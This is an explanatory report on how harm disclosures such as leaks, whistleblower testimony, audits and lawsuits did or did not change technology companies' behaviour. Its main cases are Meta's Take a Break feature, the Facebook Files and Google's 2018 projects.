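# Which harm disclosures changed technology companies' behavior, and which did not

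## Kinds of disclosure and who can act on them

A harm disclosure is information about harm that a product causes or could cause, once that information reaches people outside the team that produced it. Technology companies have faced a steady run of these disclosures since about 2014 and have responded in very different ways. In early 2018 an outside audit showed that commercial facial-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies named in the audit released new versions with lower error rates within seven months. Meta's internal research on teenagers leaked to the press in 2021. The company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not accept binding limits on teenagers' use of its apps until August 2026, when a federal judge signed them into a court order, the trade news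 site PPC Land (2026) reported.

The two cases differ in many ways, and one of them is the form in which the information came out.

### Five ways a harm becomes known

A leak occurs when someone passes internal documents to the press or to an authority without the company's consent. The source is usually a current or former employee. The documents are slides, experiment plans and chat threads, and they are persuasive because staff wrote them for each other. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, Wall Street Journal, 2020) described a 2016 presentation in which a Facebook researcher traced 64% of all joins to extremist groups to the company's recommendation tools.

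Leaked documents usually don't show what happened next. Facebook declined to tell the two reporters how it had dealt with that finding, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in public that the company tried not to recommend polarizing groups. In an undated experiment plan, Facebook staff proposed showing people fewer posts that had reached them through a reshare of a reshare, a step with "proven effects" on misinformation. Other files would be needed to establish whether the test ran and what executives made of the results.

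Whistleblower testimony is a named insider's account, given to a legislature, regulator, court or the press. A witness can explain things that company slides rarely show, such as why a proposal died or what people earned bonuses for. *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a jury in August 2026 that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. But a witness's knowledge is limited to their own teams and years at the company, and Béjar's last period at Meta ended in 2021.

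A company can also flatly deny testimony, and without the underlying documents the public cannot tell who is right. Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025) reports that two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had suppressed their work on children's safety. Meta's spokeswoman had already called the allegation a few examples "stitched together" to fit a false narrative. One of the researchers, Cayce Savage, replied in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), that the narrative was not false.

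An outside audit is a systematic test of a product by people the company does not control, most often academics or journalists. It measures what the product does, regardless of what people inside the company believe, and anyone with access can repeat the test later (a re-audit) to see whether the product has changed. The facial-analysis products suited this method well because researchers could submit a fixed set of photographs and count the mistakes. A social media feed is much harder to test from outside because it differs for every user. An audit also cannot establish what the company knew, or when. Raji and Buolamwini, who support the method, wrote in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023) that researchers still struggle to understand the real-world impact of audits.

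A regulatory finding is a public authority's formal conclusion that a company broke a rule or must change. An agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and privacy law, can demand records that no journalist could obtain, and the company normally has a chance to respond. This makes the finding harder to dismiss than a news story. But investigations are slow, and an agency can only reach conclusions about the rules it enforces, so it cannot make a finding against a feature that makes many teenagers unhappy but breaks no rule.

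Lawsuits supply a fifth kind of disclosure, and in Meta's case an unusually rich one. In the discovery stage of a US civil case, each side must hand over relevant internal documents and let the other side question its people under oath. The public does not automatically see this evidence. When a group of states sued Meta in October 2023, much of their complaint was blacked out, and newspapers reported the hidden passages only the following month, according to JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023). Evidence is harder to keep sealed later in a case, when a judge is deciding whether to hold a trial, because a party must then give "compelling reasons" for sealing it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the June ruling that sent the states' case to trial, the judge found many sealing requests overbroad and refused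 to hide material merely because a party called it confidential.

Discovery can reveal figures that a company left out of its public statements. In December 2021, the day before the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, testified to Congress, Meta published a blog post under his name about new safety features, including Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling. Meta wrote that more than 90% of teens who set the reminders kept them on. At the 2026 trial, the states produced an internal document showing that 1.8% of teens were using the feature at one point, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Mosseri admitted under questioning that Meta had not disclosed the low uptake, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Both figures were accurate, but the public could compare them only because of the lawsuit.

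Still, lawyers choose these documents to win. Meta told Scripps News, in a story KOAA carried, that the claims in one set of unsealed filings rested on "cherry-picked quotes", and that objection deserves serious consideration from a reader who sees only one side's exhibits. In the June 2026 ruling, the judge held only that a jury could reasonably side with the states, and the parties settled before the jury reached a verdict.

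### How a platform decides on a change

Most of these disclosures show that someone inside the company already knew about the harm. Following a proposal through a large platform helps explain how a known harm can persist for years. The best-documented case is Facebook between 2017 and 2020.

A team of engineers and researchers proposes a change, then tests it by giving the altered product to some users and comparing them with the rest on measures of harm and use. In 2020, for instance, Facebook surveyed users on whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad and to push them down the feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in a New York Times article, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, that the algorithm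 worked but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a gentler version, which left more of the objectionable posts in view and did not reduce use, and executives approved it.

According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, every significant change of this type to the ranking of posts needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. Disputes they could not resolve went to Zuckerberg. One proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the reach of content favored by a few hyperactive users, who were more partisan than average and more likely to behave like spammers. The policy chief, Joel Kaplan, worried about its effect on publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead, but to cut the weighting by 80%.

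Nobody in these accounts argues for harm. Kaplan described his role as bringing discipline and rigor to the process, and a former product-marketing director who helped set it up thought engineers might otherwise let their politics shape the site. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may well be true, but time spent could still have counted for a great deal. The downside of a fix appears immediately in numbers that executives watch closely, while its benefit appears in a survey or research report that may not be anyone's target. Fortune (2024) reported a July 2020 chat, which surfaced in a New Mexico lawsuit, in which one employee asked what the company was doing about adults grooming children and a colleague replied that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half".

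The same thing happened with hidden like counts. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 describe Instagram's tests of hiding the number of likes on other people's posts. Teenagers reported positive effects on themselves and others, while revenue fell by about 1%. The researchers called the case for launching the feature a judgment call, which fits those results. Instagram released it in May 2021, more than a year after the planned date, as a setting that users had to switch on.

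Companies do not always put engagement first, however. After the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Facebook demoted posts on sensitive political subjects to answer critics who accused it of profiting from controversy. The change reduced user satisfaction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Executives will accept a loss under enough outside pressure, so it matters who can apply that pressure.

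### Who can press a company, and with what

Users can leave, and some do. In a 2023 presentation that the states submitted to the court, Instagram staff noted that teens who said the app interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it. But 56% of the teens surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media, and such users cannot easily threaten a boycott. Users can also sue for damages. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the advocacy group EPIC counted thousands of suits by individuals and school districts that the states' settlement did not directly affect.

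Advertisers supply "substantially all" of Meta's revenue, in the words of the June 2026 ruling, so in principle they could hurt it faster than anyone. But they would have to act together, and safety measures tend to reduce the attention they are buying. Investors can sell their shares, vote at shareholder meetings, or sue if executives misled them. Their votes pose little threat at Meta because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the voting power.

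Staff have no formal veto either. In June 2020 Facebook employees staged a virtual walkout over Zuckerberg's refusal to remove a post by President Trump, and an internal protest group grew to more than 1,500 members. That September the company discouraged political debate in its open forums. After the November election, employees asked whether a temporary change that favored authoritative news could stay, and an executive said there had never been a plan to make it permanent. Staff can resign, as the engineer behind Sparing Sharing did, and they can disclose what they know by leaking it or testifying.

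Legislators can pass laws that bind a whole industry, but far more often they hold hearings. Hearings don't require companies to change anything, but they put executives' statements on the record, where they can be used in lawsuits years later. Mosseri and Meta's head of safety told Congress in 2021 that they did not regard the products as addictive, and the states later built part of their deception case on those answers. Meta argued that the law protects what a company says when it petitions the government. The judge declined to dismiss the claims on that ground because the states had evidence that Meta had spread the same messages to the public.

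Regulators can investigate, fine, and order changes. Many of their cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company's future conduct and that the regulator can enforce. The company typically admits no wrongdoing. If it later breaks the terms, the regulator can seek penalties for the breach without proving the original case. When a judge enters the agreement as a court order, lawyers usually call it a consent judgment. Meta's 2026 settlement took this form. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) presented the terms as a proposal that still needed court approval, and the judge signed them the same day.

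The attorneys general who negotiated it have no close equivalent in many countries. Each US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who is elected in most states and can sue a company on behalf of the state's residents. They rely mainly on state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. They can also enforce some federal laws, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before certain websites collect data from children under 13. They can sue together, as 29 states did against Meta in 2023. They can also sue over older conduct than most plaintiffs can. In the Meta case, the judge refused to apply the usual four-year time limit to the states' children's privacy claims. But they depend on earlier disclosures. To explain why they had not sued sooner, the states told the court that they had not known of Meta's internal practices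 when the alleged violations began.

Courts have the strongest powers on this list. They can compel documents and testimony, impose civil penalties, make a company surrender profits from unlawful conduct (disgorgement), and issue injunctions, which order a company to do something or to stop. California's attorney general described an injunction as the primary remedy under the state's consumer-protection law. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, limits what courts can reach by shielding online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Partly because of it, the judge confined the states' unfairness claims to three groups of features: appearance-altering filters, tools for limiting time, and Instagram's multiple accounts. A consent judgment can cover other features because the company agrees to it. Meta's requires it to hide like counts from teenagers by default, five years after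 Instagram introduced hidden like counts as an option.

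## How to tell whether a disclosure changed a company

Comparing cases fairly requires a common standard, based mostly on four questions: how far did the change go, did anyone measure its effect, has it lasted, and can anyone enforce it? A simple tally of product changes would score Instagram's hidden like counts twice, in 2021 and 2026, even though the 2021 version reached only people who went looking for a setting.

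### Four questions to ask of a change

Changes vary in how far they go, and Instagram's record from 2021 and 2022 has examples at every level. The weakest is an announcement, which only promises a change. In October 2021 Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, said on CNN that Instagram would nudge teenagers away from content that might be bad for them, according to Hypebeast's *New Instagram Feature Will Urge Teenagers to "Take a Break"* (2021). Meta's *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents* shows that teenagers did not get those nudges until June 2022.

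Changing a default goes further than offering an optional tool, because the new setting covers every user concerned unless they switch it off. In July 2021 Instagram began giving new users under 16 private accounts, whose posts only approved followers can see, instead of asking them to choose. In tests, eight out of ten young people accepted the private setting, according to Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021). Ending a practice outright is the furthest a company can go. In the same announcement, Meta said it would stop letting advertisers target under-18s by their interests or by their activity on other apps and websites.

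A change can fit one of these labels and still leave out some users. Instagram sent teenagers who already had public accounts only a notification about the benefits of going private. The private default also left out some new users. Instagram wrote in a December 10, 2021, update to *Giving young people a safer more private experience* (2021) that the change would reach the web version and Instagram Lite "over the next several weeks".

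Whether a change worked is a separate question, and the figures companies publish are often not enough to answer it. When Instagram launched the topic nudges, it reported that one in five teens who saw them during a one-week test switched to a different topic. Social Media Today objected that Instagram had not disclosed how many users were in the test or how often the nudges appeared. Even with those details, the figure would measure what teenagers looked at next, but the original worry was about how they felt. The best evidence would come from comparing the harm that prompted a feature among users who have it and similar users who don't. Without that comparison, outsiders can still check whether the feature functions. Many apparently don't. *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (Duffy, 2026) covers an outside report that reached the conclusion in the headline.

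Companies can also withdraw a change once attention fades. Facebook, for example, intended its boost for authoritative news after the 2020 election to be temporary. A feature that no longer appears under its original name may still exist as part of another. Instagram launched Quiet Mode, which silenced notifications, in January 2023 and merged it into a new feature, Sleep Mode, in September 2024.

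Enforceability matters because Meta can remove a safety feature whenever it likes unless a law, order or consent judgment requires it. Consumer-protection law partly constrains companies, because misleading people about a safety feature can lead to a deception suit like the one the states brought against Meta. But a company can often satisfy that law by correcting its public statements without changing the feature.

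The four answers can support different conclusions. For example, a court can enforce a trivial change, and a company can voluntarily make a large one and keep it for years.

### Whether the disclosure was the cause

A change can do well on all four questions even if the disclosure that came before it had no effect. Attributing the change to the disclosure requires judging what the company would have done if the information had stayed inside, which nobody can observe. Often the disclosure explains only part of the change. It might bring a planned feature forward by a year, or it might just persuade the company to publicize something that was coming anyway.

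Dates are a good first check because they can rule out a disclosure as the cause of a change. A leak in September cannot explain a decision made in July, unless the company knew in July that the leak was coming. Dates are much weaker evidence that a disclosure did cause a change. Instagram launched its Take a Break reminder three months after the Wall Street Journal published leaked research on teenagers, but by then the company faced other pressures too. BusinessLIVE's *Instagram to nudge users to ‘take a break’ from scrolling* (2021) notes that a group of state attorneys general had announced an investigation in November, and that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was due to testify to Congress the day after the launch. The leak probably helped cause both, so its direct effect may be impossible to separate from theirs.

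Comparing the company with others that nobody exposed can help. If their products improved as much over the same months, the disclosure probably did little. The facial-analysis audit allows a version of this test, because Raji and Buolamwini also examined companies that the original audit had not named. The test is harder to apply to social media. Instagram's rivals could also read the leaked research in the newspaper, and if they changed their products to avoid similar coverage, the comparison would hide a real effect. From September 2021, those rivals also had to meet the UK children's code, a set of design rules for online services that children are likely to use.

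If a company planned a change before a disclosure, that is evidence that the disclosure didn't cause the change, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Facebook's staff proposed many changes that executives watered down or never approved. An early prototype is evidence that the idea existed, but it doesn't establish that the company would have released the change without outside pressure.

Records of the decision are the most useful evidence because they can show who objected and what changed an executive's mind. They mostly come out in lawsuits, and staff who expect lawsuits may write less down. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes messages in which Instagram employees discussed advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data Mosseri would see in a presentation, to check his "litigation exposure". Mosseri testified that he was unaware of the exchange.

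A company's own explanation may not settle why it made a change. Meta attributed the private default of July 2021 to research showing that young people appreciated more privacy. That may well be true, but a good reason for the change doesn't explain why it happened that month. A company under criticism also has a motive to describe any new feature as long planned to avoid conceding that its critics got results. Explanations are more persuasive when they don't flatter the company. Mosseri, for example, had little apparent reason to invent his testimony that after the 2021 leak Instagram moved its sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and reduced access to it across the company (Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial*).

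### Take a Break, from leak to default

Instagram's Take a Break feature is worth following in full because nearly every kind of evidence about it has become public. The Journal's story on Instagram and teenagers appeared on September 14, 2021, as part of the Facebook Files, a series based on documents leaked by Frances Haugen. Instagram's head of public policy replied the same day in *Using research to improve your experience* (Newton, 2021), which described an idea for steering people away from topics they kept dwelling on but did not mention break reminders. On September 27, Mosseri wrote in Meta's *Pausing ‘Instagram Kids’ and Building Parental Supervision Tools* (2021) that the company was exploring a feature "tentatively called" Take a Break.

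Clegg said on CNN that Instagram would be "prompting teens to just simply take a break". In November, Instagram began testing a weaker feature, which Mosseri called an "opt-in control" in a post that Fortune's *Instagram tests new feature that allows users to take a break* (2021) reproduced. Users chose a length of time and got a reminder after it had passed. Instagram launched the feature in six countries on December 7. Mosseri wrote in *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) that teenagers would see notifications suggesting that they turn the reminders on.

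George Volichenko was a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, and one of his first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used the tool. He told the jury in August 2026 that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users had adopted the features meant to limit excessive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Fewer than 0.165% had switched on Take a Break and then taken the break, well below the 1.8% in the document that the states showed Mosseri the same week. The two figures may count different things, since a teenager can switch on a reminder and then scroll past it.

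Neither figure conflicts with the 90% in Instagram's launch post. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*, that number describes retention among the few who enabled the feature. If 18 teenagers in a group of 1,000 switch on the reminders and 90% of them keep them, only about 16 of the 1,000 still have reminders some time later. Instagram also published nothing at launch on how many people left the app after seeing a reminder, which would have been a more direct measure of whether the reminders worked.

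Volichenko testified that Instagram considered turning the reminder tool on by default for every teenager, but rejected the proposal because of the expected drop in core metrics. He said there was a lot of fear of large declines, which several levels of leadership would have had to explain to their superiors. This is one former employee's account, but it fits the way Facebook handled other proposals that reduced use. Instagram did turn the reminders on by default in September 2024, when it launched Teen Accounts, a set of stricter settings that it applies to teenagers automatically.

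Take a Break was an optional tool that almost nobody used for nearly three years, and then Meta made it a default. Meta measured the uptake but did not publish it. The public still has little evidence on whether the reminders reduced the time teenagers spent on the app, beyond Mosseri's verdict that they "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Making the feature a default almost automatically raises the number of teenagers who receive reminders, but that increase doesn't show whether they spend less time on the app. The feature has lasted and is stronger than the original, but no outside body could have made Meta keep it before the August 2026 consent judgment, which set binding limits on teenagers' use.

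Mosseri answered for Meta on the witness stand, denying that Instagram had stalled. "Most teens didn't want it," he said of the feature. "We decided to push forward with it anyway." AFP's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026) reports that he accepted the usage rate had been "disappointingly low" but said it had since "significantly improved." He called the early figure "entirely moot" now that the reminder was on by default. The Associated Press story *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that he also objected to the focus on one feature when Instagram had launched many.

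The last point is fair about Meta's wider record, but it isn't a defense of this feature. The claim that teenagers didn't want reminders is harder to assess. The tiny uptake could mean that few people wanted them, or that few people change their settings. Eight in ten teenagers accepted private accounts, which suggests that they will often go along with a protective setting when the app chooses it for them. If Instagram believed that most teens did not want the feature, the 90% figure gave parents a very different impression.

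The leak probably hastened the launch of a feature whose idea already existed. Instagram's reply on the day of the story did not mention break reminders, and by the end of the month the feature had a name. But Phillippa Diedrichs, a psychologist who advised Instagram, said in the launch post that she had been working with the team for eight months, or since about April, on ways to help users avoid comparing themselves with others. In *Empowering Instagram Users to Take A Break*, she traces the feature to workshops on that subject, where participants asked for tools inside the app. She has an interest in the feature's reputation and gives no date for the workshops. Instagram had also offered a daily time reminder since August 2018, so the new tool was a modest step.

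The evidence that the leak led to the 2024 default is weaker. Instagram made that change three years after the Facebook Files and about a year after the states sued, as Colorado's lawyer pointed out to Mosseri. If Volichenko is right, executives had already rejected the same change at some point after the leak.

### Protections that came before the leak

Take a Break at least came after the leak. Meta had announced several stronger protections for teenagers months before the leak, but they are easy to credit to Haugen's documents because they arrived so close to it.

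| Announced or launched | Change | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Adults cannot start private chats with teens they are not connected to | Practice ended |
| July 2021 | New users under 16 start with private accounts | Default change |
| July 2021 | Advertisers can target under-18s only by age, gender and location | Practice ended |
| **September 14, 2021** | **The Journal publishes leaked research on Instagram and teenagers** | |
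| December 2021 | Take a Break reminders | Optional tool |
| December 2021 | People whom a new teenage user doesn't follow cannot tag or mention them | Default change |
| March 2022 | Parents can see and limit time on Instagram through supervision tools | Optional tool |

On the whole, the changes Meta made before the leak went further than those it made in the six months after. Mosseri cited the private accounts in his September 27 reply to the Journal as an example of research leading to improvements, and mentioned them again in December alongside the new features. Someone who first read about the accounts in these posts could easily mistake them for a response to the leak.

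Meta's timeline needs checking as well. Its July 2021 entry lists both the launch of a sensitive content control and a default that puts under-16s on a stricter setting. But in December 2021 Mosseri wrote that everyone had the same default, and described wider use of the strictest setting for teens as an idea in its "early stages". The stricter default must have come later than the entry suggests.

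There is a fairly good case that something other than the leak led to the private accounts. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, summarized court filings in which Meta's growth team had determined by 2020 that a private default would lose it 1.5 million users. So the company had the idea, and an estimate of the loss, at least half a year before it went ahead in July 2021. The UK children's code, due to bind companies within weeks, is a better explanation for why Meta accepted that loss than documents that no newspaper had yet published. The leak could still have had a smaller effect. In December the private default was still missing from the web version and Instagram Lite, and the autumn's scrutiny may have sped up its introduction there.

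### Why there is no success rate

The known cases cannot show what share of disclosures lead to real changes. Journalists, academics and lawyers study famous disclosures, and hardly anyone studies a flaw that a researcher reported privately and a company fixed the following month. Meta's timeline has about 80 entries going back to 2010, many with no link to any well-known disclosure. Some of these may be private fixes of this kind and others routine product work, but outsiders have little way to tell which.

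Failed disclosures can also leave almost no public trace, for example when a charity writes to a company about a harm, no newspaper reports it and the company does nothing. The famous cases therefore omit unknown numbers of both successes and failures, and there is no reason to expect the two omissions to cancel out.

The quality of the evidence is uneven in a similar way. Internal records of decisions emerge mainly from lawsuits, and people tend to sue over harms that persisted. The public knows how few teenagers used Take a Break because Instagram left it optional long enough for the states to raise it at trial. If executives had accepted the opt-out proposal when staff first raised it, Volichenko's count would probably still be private, and the feature might now be a forgotten entry in Meta's timeline.

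A claim that leaks change companies' behavior a third of the time, for example, would have no sound basis. Comparisons between similar cases are more reliable, such as comparing a feature when it was optional with the same feature after it became the default, or running the same test on companies that an audit named and companies it did not.

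## Leaked internal documents

Take a Break was a small part of what followed the Facebook Files. The leak also covered how Facebook ranked posts and exempted celebrities and politicians from its rules, and the company's response varied a good deal by subject. Two leaks at Google in 2018 and one at Meta in 2025 help explain why.

### How the Facebook Files got out

Frances Haugen says in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) that she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had been radicalized online. She was the lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. In late 2020 Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team, which worked on elections and political misinformation, and Haugen concluded that the company would not change without outside help. She began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter.

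*Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) transcribes a public conversation in which the two described Haugen's last weeks at Facebook. After moving to Puerto Rico, Haugen learned that Facebook did not let employees live in US territories, so she had about a month left in the job. Horwitz flew out to see her. She spent her last weeks searching internal systems far outside her own work, including material on Instagram, where she had never worked. Almost every day, she expected to be caught. Horwitz said the Journal's standards barred him from asking for particular documents, though he admitted pushing her with questions about what mattered.

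Haugen left in May 2021 with thousands of documents, and the Journal began publishing in September. She filed eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. Her lawyers warned her that Facebook would identify her as soon as reporters asked it for comment, so she chose to go public. She appeared on the television program 60 Minutes in early October and testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5.

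Frances Haugen told the senators that Facebook's leaders knew how to make the products safer but wouldn't, because doing so would reduce profits. She mainly asked for outside access to the company's data. Regulating Facebook without it, she argued, was like regulating cars by watching them drive past. In December she repeated to a House subcommittee the charge that Facebook put profit over safety (Haugen, 2021, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*). During the Senate hearing, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone objected that she had never worked on child safety or Instagram. That was true, but her case depended on what other employees had written, and anyone could check her account against the documents.

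### What the Instagram research could support

The story on teenagers drew the most attention in the United States. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." It also reported that, among teenage users with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced those thoughts to Instagram.

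Both figures came from small groups. For the first, Facebook asked Instagram users whether they had struggled with any of 12 issues, then asked only those who had whether Instagram made that issue better or worse. The body-image result came from about 150 respondents, according to NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021). Around a third of the girls who had struggled with body image said Instagram made them feel worse, 22% said better and 45.5% said it made no difference. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

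The suicide figures came from a survey of 2,605 teenage Instagram users in the US and UK. Facebook could reach only accounts with up-to-date email addresses, so the sample was not random. Sixteen respondents, or 0.6%, reported suicidal thoughts they felt had started on Instagram. The percentages on the slide were much higher because the researchers had left out teenagers who reported no problems or said that none of their problems had started on Instagram. Facebook explained this in notes it added to the slides before releasing them. Another much-quoted finding, that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, came from focus groups of 40 teenagers whom Facebook had recruited because they were struggling.

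Facebook's head of research set out the company's objections in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). She wrote that on 11 of the 12 issues, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. She added that none of the research measured cause and effect, and that the Journal had not made clear that "one in three" referred only to girls with body-image issues.

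Most of this criticism is right, and the surveys could not support a headline as strong as "toxic for teen girls". But the complaint about "one in three" is overstated, since the Journal explained immediately afterward that the slide summarized research on girls "who experience the issues". Facebook's favorable numbers have the same weakness as the unfavorable ones, because both depend on teenagers' ability to judge how Instagram affects them. The sample sizes also have no bearing on a later set of studies, which Wells and colleagues describe as surveying tens of thousands of people in 2021 and matching their answers to records of what they did on the app. Facebook released only two slide decks, neither from that work.

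The documents are therefore poor evidence of how many teenagers Instagram harmed, but much better evidence of what Facebook's researchers believed and told executives. Criticism of the sampling also doesn't change how Facebook responded when two senators asked Zuckerberg in August 2021 for the company's research on young people's mental health. It sent a six-page letter that included none of these studies.

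### The ranking change and the exempt accounts

The leaked documents about Facebook's news feed raised a more basic problem, because the feed determines what nearly everyone on Facebook sees. In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being. According to internal memos, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had been falling and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

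*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) published the points Facebook's algorithm gave each kind of interaction. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Before those multipliers, ten long comments counted as much as 300 likes, and arguments produce many long comments. Researchers at the company reported in 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, and attributed this to the new algorithm.

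Facebook's data scientists later traced part of the problem to a component called downstream MSI. It raised a post in the feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Reducing its influence on civic and health posts cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff then proposed extending the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, the team's leader, wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was willing to test this but not to launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with MSI. Stone said publicly that partisan division had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the algorithm for polarization as a whole, but the researchers had made a narrower claim about what the algorithm rewarded.

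*Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* (Horwitz, 2021) reported on a third set of documents, which described cross-check, or XCheck, a program that exempted high-profile users from some or all of Facebook's rules. Zuckerberg had said publicly that the rules applied to everyone. The program was meant to give prominent people's posts a second review before Facebook removed them, but staff reviewed less than 10% of this content, according to a summary of Haugen's complaints in Just Security's *SEC Complaints*. One influencer's post of revenge porn reached 56 million views before it was removed.

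### What Facebook did in the next six months

Within two weeks, on September 27, 2021, Facebook made its clearest concession by pausing work on Instagram Kids, a planned version of the app for children aged 10 to 12. The plan had been unpopular since it leaked that March, as EPIC's *Facebook Pauses Development of “Instagram Kids”* (2021) notes, and state attorneys general had already objected to it. Mosseri had told the Journal shortly before publication that the project was still in the works. Months of criticism hadn't stopped it, so the leaked documents very probably determined the timing of the pause.

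Facebook paused development of Instagram Kids but conceded little else. In the announcement, it still called the app "the right thing to do," arguing that children were already lying about their age to use Instagram and would be safer on a version their parents controlled. Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel complained in *AG Nessel Releases Statement on Paused Instagram Kids Development* (2021) that the pause was the only change Facebook had announced. When executives discussed ending the project in December, Zuckerberg reportedly ruled that out.

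Take a Break followed in December and parental supervision in March 2022, both as optional tools. On XCheck, Facebook sought advice from its Oversight Board, which it created and funds to review its moderation decisions. The board had already been asking about the program, and in December 2022 it published an opinion with 32 recommendations. Meta said in a March 2023 update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021) that it would adopt 11 in full and 15 in part, take no further action on five, and keep studying one. By then it had also written formal criteria for who could join the list, cut the number of employees who could add names, and begun annual reviews. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* describes the program as covering millions of accounts. The changes to it were real, but they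 took a year or more.

Facebook made no known change to its core ranking system in those six months. In August 2021 it had announced that it would expand tests giving less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts. Hagey and Horwitz linked those tests to user surveys and to criticism over the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The Journal was already interviewing executives around that time, so Facebook may have known the reporting was coming, but no public evidence connects it to the announcement.

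Facebook put considerable effort into public relations. Fox Business' *Facebook’s pushback*, a republished Journal report, describes the company's Washington team telling Republicans that Haugen was trying to help Democrats. Its lobbyists also warned Democratic staffers that Republicans were focused on Facebook's ban on expressing support for Kyle Rittenhouse, a teenager who killed two people during unrest in Wisconsin and was later acquitted. People in both parties who knew of these conversations said the aim was to keep lawmakers from uniting behind tougher rules. Zuckerberg told employees not to apologize. Facebook considered suing Haugen but decided that this would look like silencing a whistleblower. It also restricted access to sensitive research and, in October, changed its name to Meta.

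### What became of the SEC complaints

Haugen's complaints alleged that Facebook executives had misled investors about teenagers, XCheck, the ranking change, hate speech and several other subjects. They did not ask the SEC to decide whether Facebook was harmful. Going to the SEC was sensible for an insider, because US law protects people who report to it from retaliation and allows them to receive a share of any penalty. But the allegations were hard to prove. As Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021) explained, the SEC would have had to show that particular statements were false or misleading, that Facebook knew it, and that the statements mattered to investors' decisions.

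Her lawyers filed two more complaints, on Covid and climate misinformation, as The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen’s lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors* (2022) reported that February. No enforcement action based on any of the ten complaints has become public. The SEC keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it investigated and found too little or never seriously pursued them.

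### Google in 2018

Google changed course after leaks about its military work. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo reported that Google was supplying artificial intelligence to Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. Many Google employees learned of the contract from colleagues or the press. Thousands signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Days later, Google published a set of AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

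In August 2018 The Intercept published leaked details of Dragonfly, a search engine Google was developing for China that would have blocked results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. More than a thousand employees signed a letter demanding a say in such projects. Politicians of both parties objected, and Google's privacy staff raised concerns about data the Dragonfly team was using. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

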